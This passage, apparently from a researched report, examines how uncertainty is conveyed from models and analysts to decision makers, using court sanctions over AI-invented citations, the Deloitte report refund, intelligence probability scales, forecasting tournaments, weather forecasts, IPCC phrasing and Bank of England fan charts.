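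The panel also rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the group with the tool. But in both studies the reviewers judged care from the written notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Neither study included a group that saw the advice without colours, or one that saw it with a confidence level, so neither can show what the colours contributed.

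### Court filings with invented citations

When a lawyer files a brief written with a chatbot, the judge and the opposing side usually see only the finished text. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer who had used ChatGPT cited ten invented authorities.

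An Illinois case from December 2025 shows how a fabricated citation can get through a large law firm's review. According to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, a partner generated part of a brief with ChatGPT and passed it on without checking the citation, although firm policy required anyone who used AI to review its output meticulously. She knew that other partners would review the brief. Lead counsel did, but he did not consider checking the cases part of his job. The opposing lawyers discovered that a key case did not exist, and later identified fourteen places where cited cases did not support the brief's claims. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000.

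When the partner handed over her draft, she could have noted that the passage came from ChatGPT and that nobody had looked at the case. The reviewers would then have known to check it. Without that note, the citation looked the same as the dozens of others in the brief.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk flagged invented quotations in a draft written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations, and in May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a course.

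*From Hallucination to Sanctions* (National Law Review, 2026) describes another lawyer, in the New York trademark case *Flycatcher v. Affable*, who ran his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. After he filed further false citations, the court entered judgment against his client in February 2026, so much of the loss fell on someone who had no part in deciding whether to check. In October the court ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

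People can also run out of time to check a model's output. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which the local lawyer said he had received the filing at the last minute. He took responsibility for its errors, and the judge fined only the other two lawyers.

Courts have mostly responded by insisting that lawyers verify what they file. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that one state changed its court rules to require that filings include verification that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate. Such a rule gives the court a record that someone claims to have checked, but it does not require a record of how they checked or which passages came from a model.

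### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The report was published on 4 July 2025, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The AI output therefore passed from Deloitte's staff to the department and then to the public with its errors uncorrected.

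An academic outside both Deloitte and DEWR found the errors in Deloitte's report. In emails that DEWR later released, a journalist passed on the academic's concerns, and a deputy secretary asked Deloitte for a response and an assurance by the end of the day. Deloitte's revised version of September 2025 removed invented quotations attributed to a federal judge and references to reports that did not exist, according to Fortune (2025). In an apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reported.

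In the revised version, Deloitte also disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) quotes the methodology section, which states that the department had licensed the tool and that it ran on the department's cloud account. The department and Deloitte could therefore have agreed before the work began to keep a log of model-written passages, even if the officials who received the report did not know how Deloitte had used the model. Deloitte could also have recorded in its working papers who had opened each source, and the department could have asked for that record before accepting the report.

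Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. Readers cannot verify this from the corrected references alone, because they would also need to know which findings the invented sources had supported. The apology does not mention AI. The academic inferred from the type of error and the later disclosure that the model had invented the sources, which is plausible, but the published documents don't include the model's original output.

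### How often do such failures occur?

The number of known court cases has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 decisions in Charlotin's database at the end of December 2025. By 12 October 2026 the total was 2,184, according to Vaquill, a legal software company.

These figures do not give a failure rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. If that number had grown fivefold while the cases tripled, the rate would have fallen by 40%. The count also depends on whether someone notices an invented citation, a judge writes about it and someone reports the decision to the database. According to its scope note, which beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* reproduces, the database does not cover all fake citations.

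UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% even in legal research tools that search legal documents before answering. Those rates describe answers to test questions before any lawyer could correct them, so they don't measure how often errors remain after lawyers review the answers.

### Would a confidence display have helped?

The records seldom include the chatbot's original output, so readers can't tell whether it expressed doubt that someone later deleted. Reason's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) describes a New York case in which the court ordered a lawyer to give a complete account of how she had drafted two briefs. She replied without explaining where the invented citations came from, and the court fined her $2,500.

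Even a good confidence display might not change how a careful lawyer should handle citations. Suppose looking up a case takes $20 worth of time and filing an invented one leads to a loss of $10,000. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.2%, so the lawyer should still check a citation marked "99% confident". A record of who had opened each case would be more useful than a percentage. The calculation is different for a diagnosis or a policy judgement, because nobody can settle either by looking it up.

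A warning also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the output, as the Louisiana lawyer's response to his clerk shows. But databases of failures leave out lawyers who see a warning, look up the case and delete the citation, so such cases don't show that warnings are ineffective. To find out how often lawyers catch errors this way, a firm would have to keep its drafts and compare those with warnings to those without.

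## Intelligence agencies and policy forecasting

Intelligence analysts pass uncertain judgements to busy readers who usually can't inspect the evidence. Intelligence agencies have tried for decades to improve how analysts express doubt, and researchers have tested some of the results.

### From "a fair chance" to official tables

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, President Kennedy asked the US military chiefs to assess the plan for Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. Among themselves, the chiefs put the chance of success at about 30%, but their report to Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the phrase meant the odds were favourable (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

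Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, wanted to prevent such misunderstandings by giving each estimative word a fixed range of probabilities. His 1964 article "Words of Estimative Probability" set out the problem and divided analysts into "mathematicians", who were comfortable with numbers, and "poets", who were not. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) later printed Kent's table of these ranges inside the cover of its estimates.

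In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began a trial of numerical probabilities, after senior Pentagon officials had complained for years about vague language. Analysts gave a percentage for the probability that a judgement was valid and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. The DIA then surveyed 750 readers, of whom 128 replied. Most respondents favoured the percentages, but few liked the letters. The DIA dropped the letters and put percentages on all major judgements in one of its main product lines until at least August 1977.

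Today's standards are closer to Kent's approach. The US standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Its 2007 version required analysts to state their level of confidence but did not define the levels, so agencies used them inconsistently, according to the National Intelligence University. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), ties seven pairs of phrases to ranges of probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick.

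| US phrases | US range | UK phrase | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
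| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

The American and British tables disagree in places. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" in the American table and a "realistic possibility" in the British one, so a phrase can change meaning when one ally forwards a report to the other. The British ranges also have gaps, so an analyst who believes the chance is exactly 50% has no phrase for it.

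### A threshold inside the range

Whether a phrase is precise enough depends on the reader's decision threshold. Suppose that evacuating an embassy carries a loss of 7 and an attack on a staffed embassy carries a loss of 10. By the cost-loss rule, the ambassador should evacuate if the probability of an attack is above 70%. An ambassador who reads that an attack is "likely" in the American sense, which means 55–80%, can't tell whether the probability is above that threshold. The expected loss from staying is 5.8 at a probability of 58%, which favors staying, and 7.8 at 78%, which favors evacuating.

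If the analyst believed the probability was 78% and the ambassador assumes the midpoint of the range, 67.5%, the staff will stay, at an average loss of 0.8. An ambassador with a threshold of 30% or 90% would make the same choice whether given the phrase or the number.

The Brier score averages over such differences. If the 78% is calibrated, recording it as 67.5% raises the expected score from 0.172 to 0.183, an increase equal to the square of the gap, (0.78 − 0.675)² ≈ 0.011. For judgements spread evenly from 55% to 80%, the average increase is about half as large, 0.005.

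### Why agencies keep likelihood and confidence apart

Both standards separate the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. For example, an estimate that a minister has a 50% chance of resigning may rest on several good sources or on one anonymous report.

In the British system, an analyst rates confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the sources, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. A written statement then explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. The UK government says confidence can also indicate how susceptible a judgement is to change, which makes it useful for a decision.

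Suppose the ambassador receives a low-confidence estimate that an attack is 60% likely, and a new source's report tomorrow is equally likely to move the estimate to 90% or to 30%. If the ambassador decides today, staying is better, with an expected loss of 6 compared with 7 for evacuating. If no attack can happen before tomorrow, waiting leads half the time to evacuating, with a loss of 7, and half the time to staying at a 30% risk, with an expected loss of 3. The average is 5, so waiting lowers the expected loss by 1. If the 60% estimate rests on such good evidence that tomorrow's report won't change it, waiting has no benefit. An ambassador who has to decide today should treat both estimates alike if only average losses matter.

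ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because people easily confuse the two, but the confusion still occurs. A US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election included the table of phrases but, as Friedman and colleagues point out, used none of them in its key judgements. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had intended to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could tell that the agencies differed, but not how probable any of them thought the claim was.

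### What rounding does to accuracy

Friedman and colleagues measured how much information is lost when forecasters use such phrases. They used data from a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts, all as percentages, on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Some volunteers received an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, and some worked in teams. The organisers named the top 2% of each year "superforecasters".

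The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into ranges, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range, and compared the Brier scores before and after for each question. They used the seven official US ranges, seven equal ranges, three ranges for low, moderate and high confidence, and two ranges for verbs such as "we judge", which imply only that a claim is more likely true than not. The table shows how much worse the average score became.

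| Group | Original Brier score | Seven official ranges | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Replacing probabilities with confidence levels or verbs made every group much less accurate. Replacing them with the official phrases reduced accuracy by less than 1% for most groups, and by noticeably more only for the superforecasters. The case for using numbers is therefore weaker than the paper's general conclusion suggests, at least for an agency whose analysts follow the official table.

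The very large percentages for superforecasters also need careful interpretation, because these forecasters often gave probabilities close to 0 or 100%. A forecast of 1% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounding it to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal ranges, makes the score about fifty times as large, but it is still only about 0.005. For the median question, superforecasters lost 10.2% with seven equal ranges and 1.7% with the official ones, which are narrower at both ends. Small absolute differences at the ends of the scale still matter to some readers. Someone who should act on any risk above 5% will ignore a threat reported at 1% but respond to it if the forecast is rounded to 7%.

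Rounding pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle, so coarse ranges could have improved the scores if forecasters had been badly overconfident. Rounding forecasts in the lowest and highest of the seven equal ranges did improve the median score among all forecasters, but only by 0.5%.

Friedman and colleagues then looked for the smallest number of equal ranges to which each person's forecasts could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3. In the simplest statistical model, the estimate for an otherwise average forecaster who was not a superforecaster was just under four, partly because the test can't detect small losses in people who made few forecasts. People who had received the training averaged about half a range more, as did people who worked in a team, with other factors held equal. Education, numeracy and style of thinking made no significant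 difference, so an agency may not need to recruit "mathematicians" to benefit from numbers.

The study has limits. Its forecasts were made 76 days ahead on average, and its questions had to be precise enough for a judge to record the outcome. Analysts who think in words from the start may also differ from forecasters whose percentages are later rounded. Still, scoring a phrase like "high confidence" requires first deciding what number it stands for.

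### The case for words

One reason for using words, according to the British guidance, is that readers might take "55%" as more precise than it is, when most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data. Lowenthal, whose textbook Friedman and colleagues quote, similarly asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". In the tournament, skilled forecasters' finer distinctions did improve their accuracy, which answers part of this objection. But nobody read these forecasts to make a decision, so the results can't show whether readers would trust a number too much.

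Analysts can also give a range instead of a single figure, which Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) list as an option in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. An analyst who wrote "likely, about 70–80%" would avoid false precision and still let the ambassador with a 70% threshold decide whether to act.

Analysts have their own reasons to prefer words to numerical probabilities. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) notes that many reportedly worry that managers would give probability estimates too much weight in performance reviews. One official interviewed for the paper thought that middle managers would fear a record of where they had been inaccurate. But agencies have a reason to prefer numbers, because they need such a record to find out whether their analysts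 are calibrated.

The evidence on what readers want is mixed. Most respondents to the DIA's survey liked percentages, but only 17% of the readers surveyed replied. A 1978 government review reported that Pentagon customers praised percentages, while some officials in the later interviews called probabilities "wonky" or "squishy". Preferences don't show which format people understand best. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes an experiment by Dhami and colleagues in which intelligence analysts were slightly more sensitive to verbal expressions of probability than to visual ones, but interpreted every format inconsistently.

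### Accurate crowd forecasts that few reports cited

From 2010, the US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network. Participants traded options that paid out if an event happened, so a price of 60 points on an option worth 100 implied a probability of about 60%. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and in later comparisons these were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. The tournament that supplied Friedman and colleagues' data produced a method of combining individual forecasts that was even more accurate.

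Neither the prediction market nor the forecasting tournament had much effect on intelligence reporting. One official estimated that 10 to 20 finished reports cited the market during its whole existence, and none of the officials interviewed knew of any attempt to use the tournament's method in reports. The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for all the agencies, took over the market for a while and then returned it to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service was not their job, and funding ended in 2020.

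Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew these projects and sorted each answer under one or more of five possible obstacles.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Typical comment |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | No office is responsible, and analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision makers don't see how to act on a probability |
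| Perceived efficacy | 48% | Few people know how accurate the forecasts are |
| Ease of use | 8% | Analysts have no time to try new tools |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrust methods they don't know |

One official said that most important choices don't depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. Under the cost-loss rule, that difference changes a decision only if the threshold for acting lies between the two figures, so forecasters need to find out where their readers' thresholds lie. Another official complained that the designers had aimed to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful".

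Many of those who mentioned a lack of interest thought one senior "champion" could overcome it. Analysts would have a reason to include the crowd's forecast if a high-ranking reader asked to see it in each report. Samotin and colleagues also asked whether analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Sixty percent were in favour, while opponents expected analysts to treat the rule as a formality.

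The percentages are only indirect evidence of why earlier forecasting projects failed, because the researchers coded answers to a question about how to make new projects permanent. They counted an answer under an obstacle if any one of the three researchers thought it fitted. They found their interviewees mainly through earlier forecasting projects and personal contacts. The gap between the first three obstacles and the last two is too wide for these weaknesses to explain, but the order of the first three is uncertain because 60% and 56% of 25 people differ by only one person.

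### AI-enriched intelligence

Using a model adds another handoff, from the model to the analyst. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) examined how British analysts should tell senior officials about the uncertainty of "AI-enriched intelligence". The term covers any insight partly or wholly from machine learning, including language models. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the work.

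The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and other officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a threat to an election, using outputs from a fictional but technically plausible classifier.

The officials examined these outputs much more critically than they usually would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose workings nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from other sources. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish why. They considered its output enough to start an investigation but not to justify high-stakes action. Officials who knew the technology dominated the discussion, and one of the others reported knowing too little about AI to feel confident deciding.

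The exercise used a single scenario and had no comparison group, so it shows what officials asked for but not whether more detail would have improved their decisions. The outputs also came from a classifier, and officials might react differently to a language model, which can generate fluent reasons for its conclusions.

CETaS recommends simplifying the description of uncertainty at each stage. Analysts would receive several technical measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, and reduce them to two, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. They would combine these into one rating of "statistical confidence", which would help them choose the phrase from the Probability Yardstick and the wording of the confidence statement.

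This simplification risks what Xia and colleagues call object drift, because a model's overall accuracy is not the probability that a particular output is right. Suppose 100 of 10,000 social media accounts belong to a foreign influence campaign. A classifier finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 accounts. It classifies about 95% of all accounts correctly, but only 90 of the 585 accounts it flags, or 15%, belong to the campaign. The British yardstick's phrase for a 15% probability is "highly unlikely", but an analyst who used the 95% figure would call it "almost certain" that a flagged account belongs to the campaign.

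An analyst could notice this from the detailed measures, which CETaS makes analysts responsible for evaluating, but a colleague who saw only the combined rating could not. The rating also affects both the likelihood and the confidence statement, which the yardstick system is designed to keep separate.

The other recommendations concern institutions and training:

- The body that sets British assessment standards should publish standard terms for the limits of AI, and say when a report must mention that analysts used it.
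- Final reports should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request.
- Analysts and decision makers should receive training, and officials should have the option of a short expert briefing just before a high-stakes decision.
- AI systems should need formal accreditation, and each agency should check that a system suits the particular problem.

### What has followed, and the prospects for AI forecasters

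The British guide to uncertainty appeared in March 2025, eleven months after the study, and does not mention AI. The accompanying *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) require analysts to reference their reports fully, but this would help readers trace a judgement to a model only if analysts cite the model as a source. In the United States, ODNI's directive on the agencies' use of AI, *Artificial Intelligence*, leaves analytic bias to another standard, ICD 203, which doesn't mention AI either but requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their data and methods.

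Research on analysts who use language models was also at an early stage. In July 2025, Dreslin and Baweja, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, wrote that it was still unclear how analysts interpret the uncertainty these models express. They planned to interview analysts and show them examples, but had not yet begun.

AI systems that forecast political events directly would give policymakers a probability for each question, as the crowds did. Their Brier scores would depend on how hard the questions were. On IARPA's questions, the untrained volunteers averaged 0.189 and the superforecasters 0.093, while always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. A model that scores 0.09 on easier questions hasn't matched the superforecasters. If the questions are old, the answers may also have been in the model's training text. A fair comparison has people and models forecast the same open questions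 on the same day.

Accuracy would not guarantee that anyone used an AI's forecasts, as the prediction market's record shows. An AI forecaster would also need an office to run it and a senior reader who asks for its output. Lack of transparency might be a bigger obstacle than it was for the crowd forecasts. Only two of Samotin and colleagues' 25 interviewees cited it, perhaps because so few people used the crowd forecasts, whereas all the officials in the British exercise objected to outputs that they couldn't interpret. A language model can supply the reasoning that some officials found lacking in the crowd forecasts, but a plausible explanation may not reflect how the model arrived at its number.

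It is hard to tell from public documents how much agencies already rely on such systems. CETaS deliberately excluded the maturity of AI use in British intelligence assessment from its unclassified study, and neither country's published standards require an agency to disclose when an AI forecast has influenced a decision.

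## Evidence from weather services, climate panels and central banks

Intelligence agencies keep most of their judgements secret, so outsiders can rarely check their accuracy. Weather services, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the Bank of England publish their probabilities. The three differ in how soon the outcome is known, how often similar cases recur, and who acts on the probabilities.

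### Rain and frost

A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The estimate is never exact, and small errors in it grow over the forecast period. An *ensemble forecast* accounts for this by running the model many times from slightly different starting states. If a road falls below freezing by dawn in 15 of 50 runs, the raw probability of frost is 30%.

The raw probability from a weather ensemble is the share of model runs that predict an event, much as agreement among sampled answers is the share of a language model's outputs that match. Runs that share a flaw can all be wrong together, and raw ensembles often spread too little, so forecasters correct them using past outcomes. If 15 of 50 runs predict frost, the raw probability is 30%, but if frost followed on 40% of past nights with that result, forecasters can publish 40%.

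A weather service checks its rain probabilities by taking all the days on which it gave a 30% chance and counting the wet ones. This requires many days, because even if the 30% is exactly right, 100 such days can easily include anything from 21 to 39 wet ones. With 1,000 days, the range narrows to 27–33%. A single town would need many years to collect that many, so services pool data from different towns. Neighbouring towns share their weather, however, so they add less information than separate days would.

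Some users set their decision threshold before they see a forecast. In July 2020 the United Nations released flood aid in Bangladesh before the rivers peaked, because the forecast probability of severe flooding had passed a level the agencies had agreed in advance. They therefore did not have to debate whether the probability was high enough while a flood was approaching.

### Salting a road with and without a probability

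Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, tested whether ordinary people can use numerical estimates of uncertainty. In three experiments, participants ran a simulated road maintenance company and decided whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty if the road froze. Some saw only a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, while others also saw how uncertain it was, for example as a probability of freezing. Some received advice on whether to salt, with or without the uncertainty information.

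People who saw the forecast's uncertainty salted roads more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it wasn't. They also trusted the forecast more. When forecasts had larger errors, people who saw only a temperature became reluctant to act on them, but this effect was weaker among people who also saw the uncertainty. Advice alone did not improve decisions, but advice combined with the uncertainty information gave the best results.

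A single forecast temperature omits the chance of frost, which a road manager needs to apply the cost-loss rule. Suppose salt costs $1,000 a night and the penalty for an icy road is $6,000. Salting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of frost is above about 17%. If the forecast is a low of 1°C with a 25% chance of frost, the manager should salt the road, but a manager who sees only "1°C" would probably not.

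Later studies found similar results. LeClerc and Joslyn gave 354 psychology students the same role and varied how often earlier warnings had been false alarms. Their results suggest that bad weather warnings are most effective when they include a probability (PR Newswire, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*). In *Communication of uncertainty in weather forecasts*, Marimo, Kaplan and colleagues (2012) paid University of Exeter students for picking the most probable temperature outcome. Students given uncertainty information chose better on average, and they answered faster from a graph than from a table.

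These results are more encouraging than those of most of the language model experiments described earlier, partly because the studies were designed differently. Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, whereas the salting forecasts carried real information, and the people who used them knew exactly what salt and ice would cost. An employee using a chatbot's answer seldom knows what a precaution or a mistake would cost. Grounds points out in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* that it is also unclear whether everyone benefits equally from a probability.

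### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC assesses published climate research for governments. It rates likelihood and confidence on separate scales, as intelligence agencies also do. On the likelihood scale, "virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90% and "likely" at least 66%, while "unlikely" means at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees.

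The IPCC's likelihood ranges overlap. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%, so a reader can't rule out an estimate of 95%. In the intelligence tables, each phrase has a separate range.

Frequentist methods are based on how often a procedure would give a certain result over many repetitions, while Bayesian methods update a prior degree of belief. According to Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, the IPCC uses both to calculate the likelihoods behind its phrases, so neither interpretation fits all of them. He concludes that a likelihood is only a score between 0 and 1, produced by some method, for how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis. If he is right, a city planner who puts "90%" into the cost-loss rule is treating a score as a probability, the mistake Xia and colleagues call semantic drift.

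Outcomes can't settle the question soon, because many of the statements are about the end of the century. Others are about the causes of past warming and can't be checked against a later measurement the way a rain forecast can.

### How readers understand the phrases

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people what probability they took from sentences in IPCC reports. Readers' answers differed from the official meanings even when they had the IPCC's table of those meanings in front of them.

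In 2014, Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test with 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). Lay readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought their readings closer to the official scale. According to a news summary from FERN, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people understood the phrases as the IPCC meant them when they saw only the words, and 40% did when the numbers were included.

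So the number helps, but on these figures most readers still get the wrong idea. That can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a town should build a flood wall only if the risk of a certain flood is above 20%. In the report, the flood is "very unlikely", meaning at most 10%, but the council takes this to mean 25% and pays for a wall the town doesn't need. The studies measured what readers understood, not what they would have built, so they can't show how often misreadings change decisions.

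Budescu (2016) recommended to the IPCC that its authors print a numerical range with each probability phrase and narrow it where the evidence allows. If "likely" meant 60–85% by default, for example, they could write "likely (65–75%)". A fixed table doesn't allow this, because it gives a phrase the same range for every author, even though one may know much more than another.

### Fan charts and the committee's judgement

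The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets the UK's main interest rate to keep inflation at 2%. A rate change affects inflation most over the following one or two years, so the committee has to act on a forecast. A *fan chart* shows this forecast as shaded bands that spread out into the future. The Bank's July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) explains that inflation should land in the darkest, central band 30 times out of 100, and somewhere inside the fan 90 times out of 100.

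For most of the chart's history, the Bank took the fan's basic width from its past forecast errors. The committee then applied its judgement, and could tilt the fan upwards if it thought inflation more likely to overshoot the central forecast than to undershoot it. Aikman and Barwell, in *The Bernanke Review*, a 2024 collection of economists' essays, note that the Bank did not use its main economic model to generate the fans. Readers could not easily tell whether a wide fan reflected large past errors or the committee's worries about the future.

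The Bank was already testing its fan charts in 2005, when Elder, Kapetanios and colleagues ran formal and informal checks on them in *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* that the charts were relatively well calibrated for inflation and less so for economic growth. A statistical method that estimates the range of outcomes directly from economic data did better than the fan charts in some respects, particularly for extreme outcomes.

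However, the record contains few independent tests of the forecasts. The Bank has published fan charts in this form four times a year since February 1996, but each one covers up to three years, so a single shock can make many overlapping forecasts wrong at once. Thirty years contain only ten three-year periods that don't overlap. Even if the fan charts are perfectly calibrated, there is a 26% chance that two or more of ten independent outcomes will fall outside the 90% range.

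### The Bernanke review

Inflation after the pandemic reached 11.1% in 2022, a figure the Economics Observatory compares with the Bank's fan chart from February that year. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, made twelve recommendations, including dropping the fan charts. He argued that their conceptual foundations were weak, that they conveyed little the Bank couldn't say more directly, and that they attracted little public attention. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios and describe the risks in words.

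*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, despite their large errors, were still accurate compared with common benchmarks. In its official reply, the Bank committed to act on all twelve recommendations (Bank of England, 2024). It agreed that fan charts had not been an effective way to tell the public about risks, but left open whether scenarios could fully replace them.

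Several contributors to Aikman and Barwell's collection had doubts about scenarios. Charles Goodhart argued that the number of possible scenarios is huge and that choosing among them is even more arbitrary than drawing a fan chart. Aikman raised the problem of accountability. Over a long period, anyone can count how often inflation fell inside each band of a fan chart, but it isn't clear what would make a scenario a failure.

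### What the Bank has published since

In April 2026, with a conflict in the Middle East pushing up energy prices, the Bank of England published three scenarios instead of a central forecast. Taylor, a member of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, said in the speech *Central reservations* that the only recent precedent was May 2020.

In July the central forecast returned, with a "milder" and an "adverse" scenario beside it. The fan charts remained, but in a reduced role. Their width is now based only on past forecast errors, excluding those from the pandemic. The committee no longer tilts them, so readers had to learn from the text and the scenarios that it considered strong inflation a greater risk than weak inflation. Excluding the pandemic is also a judgement. It makes the fan narrower, so outcomes can be expected to fall within it on 90 occasions out of 100 only if nothing as disruptive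 happens again.

The Bank of England's November forecast illustrated Aikman's objection. In July, the Bank's adverse scenario had inflation peaking at 4.5% in the second quarter of 2027. In November, the Bank expected inflation to reach about 5% by the middle of that year, above the worst path it had published in July. The Bank had warned in July that inflation could go even higher, and it gave the adverse scenario no probability, so the new forecast doesn't prove the July report wrong. Once the 2027 figure is published, people will be able to check whether it fell inside July's fan chart, but they won't be able to score the scenarios.

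Research by the Bank's staff and outside economists has also given new reasons to use fan charts. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh*, showed 300 members of the public and 75 experts inflation forecasts for invented economies in different formats, and asked how likely inflation was to fall within a given range. About 50% of the public answered correctly from a fan chart, 42% from a dial like a speedometer and 17% from a plain range. A single line gives no information about that likelihood, but more than three quarters of the public gave a probability anyway.

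They then showed 1,600 people a sequence of forecasts and outcomes. At first, people who saw a single line kept their expectations slightly closer to the central bank's forecast than people who saw a fan chart. After the forecast missed, expectations moved sharply away from it, but less so among people who saw the fan chart. As in the salting result, uncertainty information reduced the effect of forecast errors.

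The experiment addresses only part of Bernanke's criticism. It paid participants to study the charts, whereas he had complained that few people look at them, and it did not test scenarios. The invented central bank also made the best possible forecasts, and its 90% fan contained 90% of outcomes, so people were right to keep trusting it after a miss. A fan around a poor forecast might preserve trust that the forecaster doesn't deserve.

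### Feedback, repetition and control

The table sets the three institutions beside the office assistant of the earlier sections.

| | Time until the outcome | Repeated cases | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather service | Hours or days | Thousands a year, with the same definition of rain or frost | Road managers, aid agencies, households |
| IPCC | Often decades, sometimes never | Few | Governments |
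| Bank of England | Up to three years | Four overlapping forecasts a year | The committee that also owns the forecast |
| Office assistant | Minutes if someone checks, otherwise perhaps never | Hundreds a day, of many kinds | The employee or a reviewer |

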